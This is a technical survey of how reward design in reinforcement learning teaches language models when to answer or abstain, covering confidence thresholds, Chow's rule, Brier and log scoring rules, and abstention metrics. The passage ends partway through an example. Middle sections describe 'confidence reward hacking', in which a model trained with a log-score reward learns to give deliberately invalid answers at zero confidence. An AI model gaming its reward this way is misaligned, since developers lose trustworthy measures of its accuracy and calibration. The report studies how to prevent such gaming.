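# Calibration and abstention in reinforcement learning with confidence thresholds

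## Background: answering, abstaining and stating confidence

A language model asked a factual question will usually answer, even when its answer is unlikely to be right. One way to change this is to set a confidence threshold, a probability t above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain by saying "I don't know". Several research groups have tried to teach models this rule by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so the results depend heavily on how the responses are scored.

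Suppose someone asks a model what year a small town's bridge opened. The model's best guess, 1931, has a 40% chance of being right. If the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, answering scores 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Under this rule, answering has the higher expected score at any chance above zero, even 0.4%.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with a 0.4 chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from answering, so it does better to abstain and score 0. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and answering is better. The penalty determines how confident a model needs to be before it answers. A penalty of λ implies a threshold of λ/(1+λ), which the next section derives.

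### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact, persist because of this arithmetic. Their argument has one part for each of the two stages of training.

Pretraining fits a model to a large body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would still make errors, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the rate of misclassification, less some correction terms. Models are prone to errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, so if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20%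 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but that depends on how answers are graded. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who has no reason to leave a blank. They prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer the grader will accept. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score chat responses on a ten-point scale, and its rubric could easily rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about four older tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

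A benchmark can shape a model without serving as training data, because developers use benchmark scores to choose among datasets, algorithms and finished models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), the journal version of the argument, reports an experiment on this, which added a crude safeguard to four leading models. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. A developer who went by accuracy would reject the safeguard. If each error loses a point, the ranking reverses, and the safeguard raises Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.43 to 0.52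 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21.

The incentive is real and acts in the direction the theory predicts, but an experiment on finished models can't determine how much of the guessing in today's models comes from it.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses grades to shape a model's behavior more directly. It trains the model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result, and uses the grade as the reward. Many recent RLVR projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) lays out GRPO's arithmetic.

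For each question, the model generates a group of responses, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A checker gives each response a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward to get that response's "advantage". (Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the numbers on a common scale.) The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. It repeats this on other questions, many thousands of times.

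In the bridge example, suppose the model generates ten responses: four with the right year, five with a wrong year, and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the average is 0.4. Each right answer then has an advantage of +0.6, while each wrong answer and the "I don't know" have −0.4, so the algorithm discourages the honest response exactly as strongly as each wrong one.

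When a question is so hard that no response in the group is correct, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the group provides no training signal. Under this reward, training therefore makes abstention less likely whenever another response in its group is correct, and never directly makes it more likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way as a "good test-taker" rather than an "honest communicator".

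If each error loses a point, the same ten responses average −0.1. Relative to that average, the right answers score +1.1, the wrong ones −0.9, and "I don't know" +0.1. Abstaining is now slightly better than the model's average behavior on this question, so training makes it slightly more likely. Training increases the probability of the right answers more, as it should.

### Telling the model the penalty

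Some national exams penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty to the model in the question itself. Their instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the instruction can ask for a best guess.

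Prompts should state the penalty for wrong answers because no single level of caution suits every penalty. If a benchmark hides its penalty, the ranking of models depends on that undisclosed choice, since a light penalty favors models that answer more often and a heavy one favors models that abstain more. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can score best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want this instruction added to the benchmarks developers already care about, because they expect another specialist hallucination test to have little influence alongside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

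The *Nature* version calls this an "open rubric" and mostly describes it instead as partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The incentive is the same, and the wording is easier to follow. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely attach a threshold to their questions. They also note that, within one prompt, the scheme penalizes a made-up acronym as much as a made-up elevator load limit, though the acronym does less harm, and that a reply such as "I would guess 1931" doesn't fit neatly into right, wrong or abstained.

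### Four measures on one example

Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the SimpleQA questions twice, first alone and then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
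| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. On the plain questions, it was about 37% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. It was about 43% for GPT-5-mini, which answered 36.8% of the questions and got 16.0% of the full set right, and about 21% for o4-mini. Neither number means much alone, since a model could answer one easy question correctly, decline the other 4,325 and have a selective accuracy of 100%.

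Forced accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right when it may not abstain, and the last two rows approximate it. On the plain questions, o4-mini had the higher raw accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0%, so a leaderboard would have ranked it first. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, because its abstentions had been lowering its score on the plain questions.

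When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Similarly, a model that attaches a confidence q to each answer is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other values of q. Calibration is different from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose answers are all wrong has no calibration error if it gives each one 0% confidence, while a model that is always right but always gives 0% confidence is as badly calibrated as possible.

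Kalai and colleagues apply the term "behavioral calibration" to models that never state their confidence as a number. A model is behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold in the prompt and abstains when it is below. An auditor can test for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

The word "calibrated" can mislead readers of the two papers. In the pretraining half of the argument, it refers to the probabilities a model assigns to whole pieces of text, and the conclusion is that a model that never hallucinates must be poorly calibrated in this sense. That has no bearing on whether a model can state honest confidence in its answers.

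### Whether a model can tell

All of this assumes that something inside the model tracks its chance of being right. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute this assumption in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct rebuttal of the preprint. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes one token after another. They argue that it has no mechanism for withholding output, so it never "chooses" to guess, and that its token probabilities reflect how common a pattern was in the training text and carry no information about what is true. On their view, a model rewarded for "I don't know" learns to produce those words in contexts that resemble ones that called for them, which is still pattern completion. They conclude that only an outside component can cure hallucination, and they present a "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks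 the claims that fail. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

The preprint offers a partial answer to claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that never hallucinates. The program uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to anything they don't cover. But it isn't a transformer trained on text, and it looks rather like a Licensing Oracle.

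On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined. This raised the share of questions it answered by 61.7 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only 5.8 points. It therefore got about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The 9% is a rough estimate because a model's answers vary from run to run. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the signal behind these abstentions statistical rather than epistemic, but a policy of abstaining can still rely on it.

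They may still be right about their narrower worry, that the signal is weakest where there is the least training text, which is where a user needs it most. Even on the questions it chose to answer, GPT-5-mini was wrong more often than right, with a success rate of 43%.

Another objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts that suitable thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but worries about their effect on the experience of using a chatbot. People want confident answers, and estimating confidence takes more computation than guessing. Xing sees business incentives as the real obstacle. These may well be reasons for a company not to release a model that follows such thresholds, but they don't affect whether anyone can train one.

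### Three reasons for not answering

This report is about questions that have an answer, but where the model is uncertain of it, as with the bridge question. This case is easy to confuse with two others.

Some questions are unanswerable. For example, some questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ask who probably committed a crime when the text gives no grounds for suspecting anyone. The correct option is "unknown", and a model that picks it earns full marks with no threshold involved. It is not always clear whether a question counts as unanswerable. A private person's unlisted birthday exists, but a model has at most a one in 365 chance of guessing it, so it should abstain under any sensible threshold. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, gives unanswerable questions as the reason accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable models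 become.

A model may also decline a request because the request is harmful or against its developer's policy. This is called refusal, and it doesn't depend on the model's chance of being right, since the model may know the answer. The literature doesn't always use the word this way. Wu and colleagues, for example, write "refusal" for what this report calls abstention.

### Three ways to train the policy

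The simplest reward design has a fixed penalty for errors. The TruthRL system gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The model does not need to be told the threshold, but it learns only that one. Getting a more cautious model requires retraining with a larger penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

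In a second design, the model always answers and states its confidence q, and the reward favors stating q honestly. A rule outside the model then hides the answer if q is below the threshold t. The same trained model works for every threshold, provided its stated confidence is accurate. RLCR trains a model to report confidence in this way, and Wu and colleagues built their own version.

The third design trains the model with explicit confidence targets. The prompt contains t, the reward uses the corresponding penalty, and t varies between training questions, so a single model has to learn to adjust its caution to the threshold it is given. The model itself decides whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this, but their model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. In October 2026, He and colleagues reported that they had traced this failure to the training algorithm and the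 size of the penalties. After they changed both, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold in the prompt went from 0.1 to 0.9.

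## Theory: how penalties imply thresholds and scoring rules

Fixed penalties, stated confidences and thresholds in the prompt all rest on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p is above the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ), and abstaining does when p is below it. Solving for λ gives t/(1 − t), the penalty in the instruction that Kalai and colleagues propose.

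At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If the model's answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain even though its answer is probably right. At p = 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

He et al. write the expected score from answering as (p − t)/(1 − t), so a wrong decision about whether to answer has little effect when p is close to t. At t = 0.75, a model that answers when it should abstain loses an average of 0.04 points if p = 0.74 and 2 points if p = 0.25.

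Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given its answer, the objective chance that the answer is right is 0 or 1, since the bridge either opened in 1931 or it didn't. The remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information and computation. One can think of the probability p as the share of questions the model would get right among all those that look the same to it as this one.

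If a model follows the rule exactly, every question it answers has p above t. Its selective accuracy is the average of those values, so it is at least t, and usually a good deal higher. But a model can also reach a selective accuracy of t without following the rule. Suppose half of a model's questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.6. At t = 0.75, it should answer only the easier half, and 90% of its answers will be right. If it answered everything, 75% would be right, but each of the harder answers would lose 0.6 points on average. Telling a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident is therefore different from telling it to make sure 75% of its answers are right.

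### Chow's rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits the threshold rule to Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the best classifier rejects an input when its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c, and otherwise picks that class. The threshold t is therefore 1 − c, so a rejection penalty of 0.25 gives t = 0.75.

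The same framework lets c vary by input. A language model could then have a higher threshold for a question about drug doses than for one about film trivia.

In Chow's setting, a threshold below 0.5 never leads to a rejection when there are only two classes, because the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%. Likewise, thresholds below 0.25 have no effect on a multiple-choice test with four options. Open-ended questions mostly lack such a minimum. On the bridge question, for example, a model's best guess can have an arbitrarily low probability.

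Following the rule only requires determining whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where once p is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96. This is convenient for anyone who wants a single cautious model, but it also means that training with one fixed penalty gives a model no incentive to distinguish 0.81 from 0.99.

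Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but a real system has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported that this worked better for classifying remote-sensing images. Similarly, if a language model were overconfident about birthdays and underconfident about chemistry, no single threshold on its estimates would suit both subjects.

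### Different rewards, same decision

The papers on this topic use several sets of rewards that look unrelated. For any three numbers, answering pays when

p > (abstain − wrong)/(correct − wrong),

provided a correct answer earns more than a wrong one. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number leaves this ratio alone, and so does adding the same number to all three.

Start from 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Multiplying by 1 − t gives (1 − t, 0, −t). Doubling that and adding 2t − 1 gives (1, 2t − 1, −1). At t = 0.75, the average scores look like this:

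| Correct, abstain, wrong | Answering at p = 0.7 | Answering at p = 0.8 | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0, −0.75 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.75, 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The last row is the partial-credit version from the *Nature* article. In every row, abstaining has the higher expected score at p = 0.7, and answering does at p = 0.8. The second row also follows from Chow's costs when they are converted to rewards and shifted so that abstaining scores zero.

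The main practical difference is the size of the rewards. In the original version, the penalty is 99 points at t = 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1, whereas rewards in the middle two rows stay between −1 and 1. This doesn't change which action is best, but He and colleagues found that it affects the training algorithm considerably.

### A reward for stated confidence

So far, the model has used a known threshold t to decide whether to answer. In other setups, the model states a confidence q without being given t, and an outside rule applies the threshold. Wu and colleagues derive a reward for this case by averaging the threshold reward over every t from 0 to 1.

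The calculation is short with the (1 − t, 0, −t) version. Thresholds above q lead to an abstention, which earns nothing, so only thresholds from 0 to q count. A correct answer earns the integral of 1 − t over that range, which is q − q²/2. A wrong answer earns the integral of −t, which is −q²/2. Doubling both gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, or in one formula

reward = 2q·correct − q²,

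where "correct" is 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues start from the (1, 2t − 1, −1) version and get this result directly, because the extra 2t − 1 averages to zero.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals

p² − (q − p)².

The model controls q and does best by setting q = p, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². In the bridge example, p = 0.4, so reporting 40% scores 0.16 on average, while reporting 90% scores 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09.

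A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being correct, because any other report leads to the wrong choice at some thresholds. If the true probability is 40% and the model claims 90%, its answer is shown at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, where abstaining has a higher expected score. If it claims 10%, its answer is hidden at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, where answering has the higher expected score. The squared gap (q − p)² adds up these losses.

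A score for stated probabilities is a proper scoring rule if honesty is the best policy on average, and the formula above contains the best-known example. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, (q − correct)². The averaged reward can be rewritten as

correct − (q − correct)²,

or one point for being right, minus the Brier score. This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR. They arrived at it from the other direction, by adding a calibration term to the usual reward for accuracy, with no thresholds in the derivation.

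### Why the point for being right matters

It isn't obvious that such a sum works, because the Brier term on its own can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that might be right. Giving the bridge answer with honest confidence has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p) = 0.24, while answering "the year 3000" with 0% confidence has a penalty of 0. Damani and colleagues worried that a reward mixing accuracy and calibration might leave some of this incentive in place.

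They proved that their reward doesn't favor deliberate errors. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the answer's probability p of being correct. Among answers with q = p, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Both results follow from the formula above. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. It is 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, 0.01 for one with a 10% chance, and 0 for a deliberate error.

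The incentive to be right becomes weak when p is low. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, whereas raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.0875. A plain accuracy reward would add 0.05 in both cases. The theorem shows which answer has the highest expected reward, but on hard questions that reward may be only slightly higher than a useless answer's.

Damani and colleagues also worked out which other scoring rules could replace the Brier score. Suppose the reward is a fixed bonus for a correct answer minus a penalty from a proper scoring rule. The expected reward for honestly reported confidence rises with p as long as, at every level of confidence, a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one. With the Brier score, the penalty for being right at confidence p exceeds the penalty for being wrong by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1,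 so a bonus of 1 is just enough.

The logarithmic score, another popular proper rule, fails this test. It adds ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, both negative numbers. A right answer with very low confidence therefore has an enormous penalty, and no finite bonus can make up for it at every p. With a bonus of 1, the honest expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

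which comes to about −0.27 for the bridge. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0. The honest answer only pulls ahead when p exceeds about 0.648.

Damani and colleagues built a small experiment to test whether a model would find this loophole. Each task has five "arms", numbered options that come up with fixed but unknown probabilities. The model gets zero to five past draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. It may also output −1, an invalid answer, with a confidence of 0. The tasks are meant to be very uncertain. If every combination of probabilities is equally likely, the chance of a sixth identical draw is only 0.6 even after five, which is below the 0.648 cut-off.

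They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 of these tasks with each reward. With the Brier reward, the model predicted the next arm correctly 34.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing at random, and its average calibration error was 0.02. With the log reward, it learned to output −1 on nearly every task. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0, so it would look like the better model to a developer who checked only calibration.

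This task was built to expose the problem. The log reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but in later experiments on other question sets, models gave up on the harder questions.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this loophole "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and determine exactly which rewards avoid it. They allow any pair of reward functions, f(q) for a correct answer given with confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one, so the bonus for being right can now vary with confidence.

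The argument starts with a model whose best answer has probability p = 0.4 of being correct, under a reward whose expected value for honest reporting is higher at p = 0.2. The model can give its best answer half the time and gibberish the other half, and always report 20% confidence. It is then right 20% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it gets a higher expected reward than if it always gave its best answer and reported 40%. To prevent this, the expected reward for honest reporting must never fall as p rises.

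Tan and colleagues prove that a reward is safe in this sense, and also favors honest confidence, exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Raising q never lowers the reward for a correct answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- The two effects balance at q = p. If a model states its confidence honestly, a tiny increase in q gains as much on its right answers as it loses on its wrong ones. In symbols, q·f′(q) = −(1 − q)·g′(q).
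- At the lowest confidence, a correct answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition is the one that catches the hackable rewards. If it holds at the bottom, it holds everywhere, because f only rises from there and g only falls. (These conditions allow a reward under which honesty merely ties with dishonesty. The plain accuracy reward passes for that reason, since it pays the same whatever confidence the model states. A slightly stricter version rules out ties.)

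Averaging the original reward (1, 0, −t/(1 − t)) over thresholds t with any non-negative weights w(t) gives a safe reward, provided the weights have a finite total up to every q below 1. Conversely, every safe reward is such a weighted average plus one constant for correct answers and another for wrong ones, where the first is at least as large as the second. The Brier-type reward and the threshold rule therefore describe the same family of rewards.

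"Weight every threshold equally" is ambiguous because the equivalent triples from earlier differ in size, and their size acts as a weight when we average over t. Equal weights on (1 − t, 0, −t) give half the Brier-type reward. Equal weights on (1, 0, −t/(1 − t)) give q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalizes confident errors much more because the penalties are so large at high thresholds. Both rewards are highest in expectation at q = p. Under the Brier-type reward, overstating confidence by 0.2 loses as much expected reward as understating it by 0.2, whereas under the other reward overstating loses more. A designer can therefore use the weights to choose which kind of miscalibration to penalize more.

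Real models also tend to state confidence in whole percentages. Tan and colleagues show that, for rewards in this family, the best choice is the whole percentage just above or just below p, so rounding does little harm.

### A log-type reward that works

Wu and colleagues derive a second, logarithmic reward from thresholds. To emphasize the two ends of the scale, where a user wants either a best guess, however uncertain, or near certainty, they weight each threshold in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). They leave out thresholds within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, because the weight grows without bound there. Averaging the (1 − t, 0, −t) reward with these weights gives ln(q/ε) for a correct answer and ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) for a wrong one. They divide both by ln((1 − ε)/ε) to keep the rewards between −1 and 1, and treat any confidence below ε as ε and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε.

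Apart from that division, this reward is the log score plus a constant that depends on whether the answer is correct. The constant is larger for a correct answer by ln((1 − ε)/ε), about 4.6 when ε is 0.01, so the reward in effect includes a bonus for being right. This is exactly the bonus that Damani and colleagues' condition requires, because the truncation stops the log penalty at ε, where the penalties for right and wrong answers also differ by ln((1 − ε)/ε).

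Truncating the log score isn't enough by itself to remove the incentive for deliberate errors. With a cutoff at 0.01 and a bonus of only 1, a deliberate error would still have a higher expected score than an honest attempt at p = 0.4. Averaging over thresholds automatically supplies a large enough bonus, because a model that reports the lowest possible confidence abstains at every threshold in the average and so earns 0 whether it is right or wrong.

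The following table applies Tan and colleagues' last condition to each reward. The final column gives the expected reward for an honest answer to the bridge question, which can be compared with the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer earns at the lowest confidence.

| Reward | Correct, at lowest confidence | Wrong, at lowest confidence | Honest answer, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
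| Brier score only | −1 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Accuracy plus Brier score | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy plus twice the Brier score | −1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy plus log score | −∞ | 0 | −0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues' log-type reward, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The fourth row shows that doubling the Brier score's weight to emphasize calibration makes deliberate errors the better choice whenever p is below 0.5, so the Brier score is not safe in itself.

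### Which trade-offs are forced

Abstaining always gives up some chance of answering correctly. For example, suppose a model that follows the threshold rule perfectly faces ten questions whose values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and so on down to 0.05.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4.55 | 2.45 | 65% |
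| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

As coverage rises, selective accuracy falls, because the model is less sure of each question it adds. No reward can avoid this while the model's values of p stay the same. Raising the threshold also reduces the number of right answers, because the model declines some questions it would have got right. Only a model whose p was always 0 or 1 could abstain without losing any right answers.

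As the threshold rises, each right answer given up prevents fewer errors. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 removes 2.55 expected errors and gives up only 0.45 right answers, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 0.80 errors and gives up 1.20 right answers. Chow found the general law, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies to quantum measurements. If you plot errors against rejections, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold, meaning the chance of error at which the system starts to reject (1 − t in the notation here). Each additional abstention therefore prevents 1 − t expected errors and loses t expected right answers.

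A better model has a different list of p values and so a different curve. It may be more accurate, which raises the values overall, or it may be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which spreads them out. The spread matters even when calibration is perfect. A model that gave 50% confidence to all ten questions above would be calibrated on average, since half its answers would be right, but it would answer every question at a threshold of 0.3 and none at 0.7. The Brier-type reward reflects the difference, averaging 0.25 per question for this model and about 0.33 for one that states each p correctly.

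Accuracy and calibration do not conflict in this way. Under any strictly safe reward, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. Training may stop well short of this optimum, however, and Tan and colleagues allow that a model with limited capacity, or one that is hard to train, may have to give up some accuracy for calibration or the reverse. If better calibration comes with lower accuracy in an experiment with such a reward, the cause is the training, not the incentives the reward creates.

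### "Calibrated" models that must hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated language model must make some things up. This seems to contradict the preceding paragraph, but the theorem uses "calibrated" in the pretraining sense, which concerns the text a model produces and not its stated confidence.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" treats a language model as a probability distribution over documents, which the model generates without being asked a question. Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim that no rule could predict, such as that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated in this sense if it produces claims about as often as people write them. More precisely, the claims that the model generates with probability z must have an average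 probability of z in natural text.

The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If half of your samples from a large collection are things you have seen exactly once, then roughly half of what you sample next will be new. Suppose that half of the lunch posts in the training text appear exactly once. Then about half of future lunch posts will contain claims that are absent from the training text, and a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to such claims. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones because there are countless meals Alexa Wilkins didn't have. Almost all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

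With a probability of at least 99%, and on the simplifying assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007, and for most kinds of arbitrary fact the term before it is tiny.

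The "must" in the title has exceptions. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of articles and books usually appear many times in the training text, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, although models are notorious for doing so. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. And they say hallucination isn't inevitable, because developers can train a model further and give up some of this kind of calibration.

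Abstention is one way to do that, but the 2024 theorem doesn't include it. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues add questions and "I don't know" responses to the model. The lower bound keeps nearly the same form, but it now depends on the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. If more training examples had "I don't know" as the response, the bound would be lower. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible by describing an efficient procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above it.

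Their theorem also permits a model that always says "I don't know". Such a model never makes an error, but its miscalibration term is large. Suppose 90% of birthday questions in the training text are answered and the other 10% get "I don't know". The model's miscalibration is then 0.9 by Kalai and colleagues' measure. Training a model to fit the text discourages this behavior. Kalai and Vempala remark that "actually never mind, I have no idea" is an unlikely way to continue a sentence if nobody writes that way.

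A model that learns to abstain on questions like the one about the bridge will therefore usually become less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it answers "I don't know" where the training text would have given a year. This change doesn't make its stated confidence less accurate.

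## How a policy that can abstain is scored

The ideal policy in the theory uses the exact value of p for every question. A trained model has only a rough estimate of p, and researchers use at least ten measures of how well it performs with that estimate. Different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Coverage, risk and utility

Suppose a model faces N questions at a threshold t. It gets C of them right and E wrong, and declines the rest. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use three measures:

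coverage = (C + E)/N

selective risk = E/(C + E)

utility = ((1 − t)·C − t·E)/N

Utility is the average score under the (1 − t, 0, −t) rewards from the theory. Since selective accuracy is C/(C + E), the last formula is the same as

utility = coverage × (selective accuracy − t).

Utility is therefore positive only if selective accuracy exceeds the threshold. A model with negative utility does worse than one that declines every question, which has a utility of 0. When Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative utility.

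Selective risk means little when coverage is tiny. Terven and colleagues put a confidence filter on the model Qwen3-14B, and at a threshold of 0.85 it released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so the selective risk was 0%. On a second set of 500 questions it released one answer, which was wrong, so the risk was 100%. The utilities were 0.00015 and −0.0017, both close to the score of zero for abstaining on every question.

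The short formula for utility applies only to one threshold at a time. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the same filter had an average coverage of 20.2% on the trivia questions and a pooled selective risk of 23.0%. Putting those figures into the formula with the average threshold, 0.75, gives a utility of 0.004, but the true average is 0.024 because nearly all the answers came at the lower threshold.

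The counts C and E also depend on how responses are graded. For instance, Terven and colleagues count an empty or cut-off response as an error, and automatic graders sometimes mark correct answers as wrong.

### Two equally accurate models

Models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B reports 0.99 on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, then reports 0.80 on the other fifty and gets 15 right. A rule outside the models hides any answer whose confidence is below t = 0.75.

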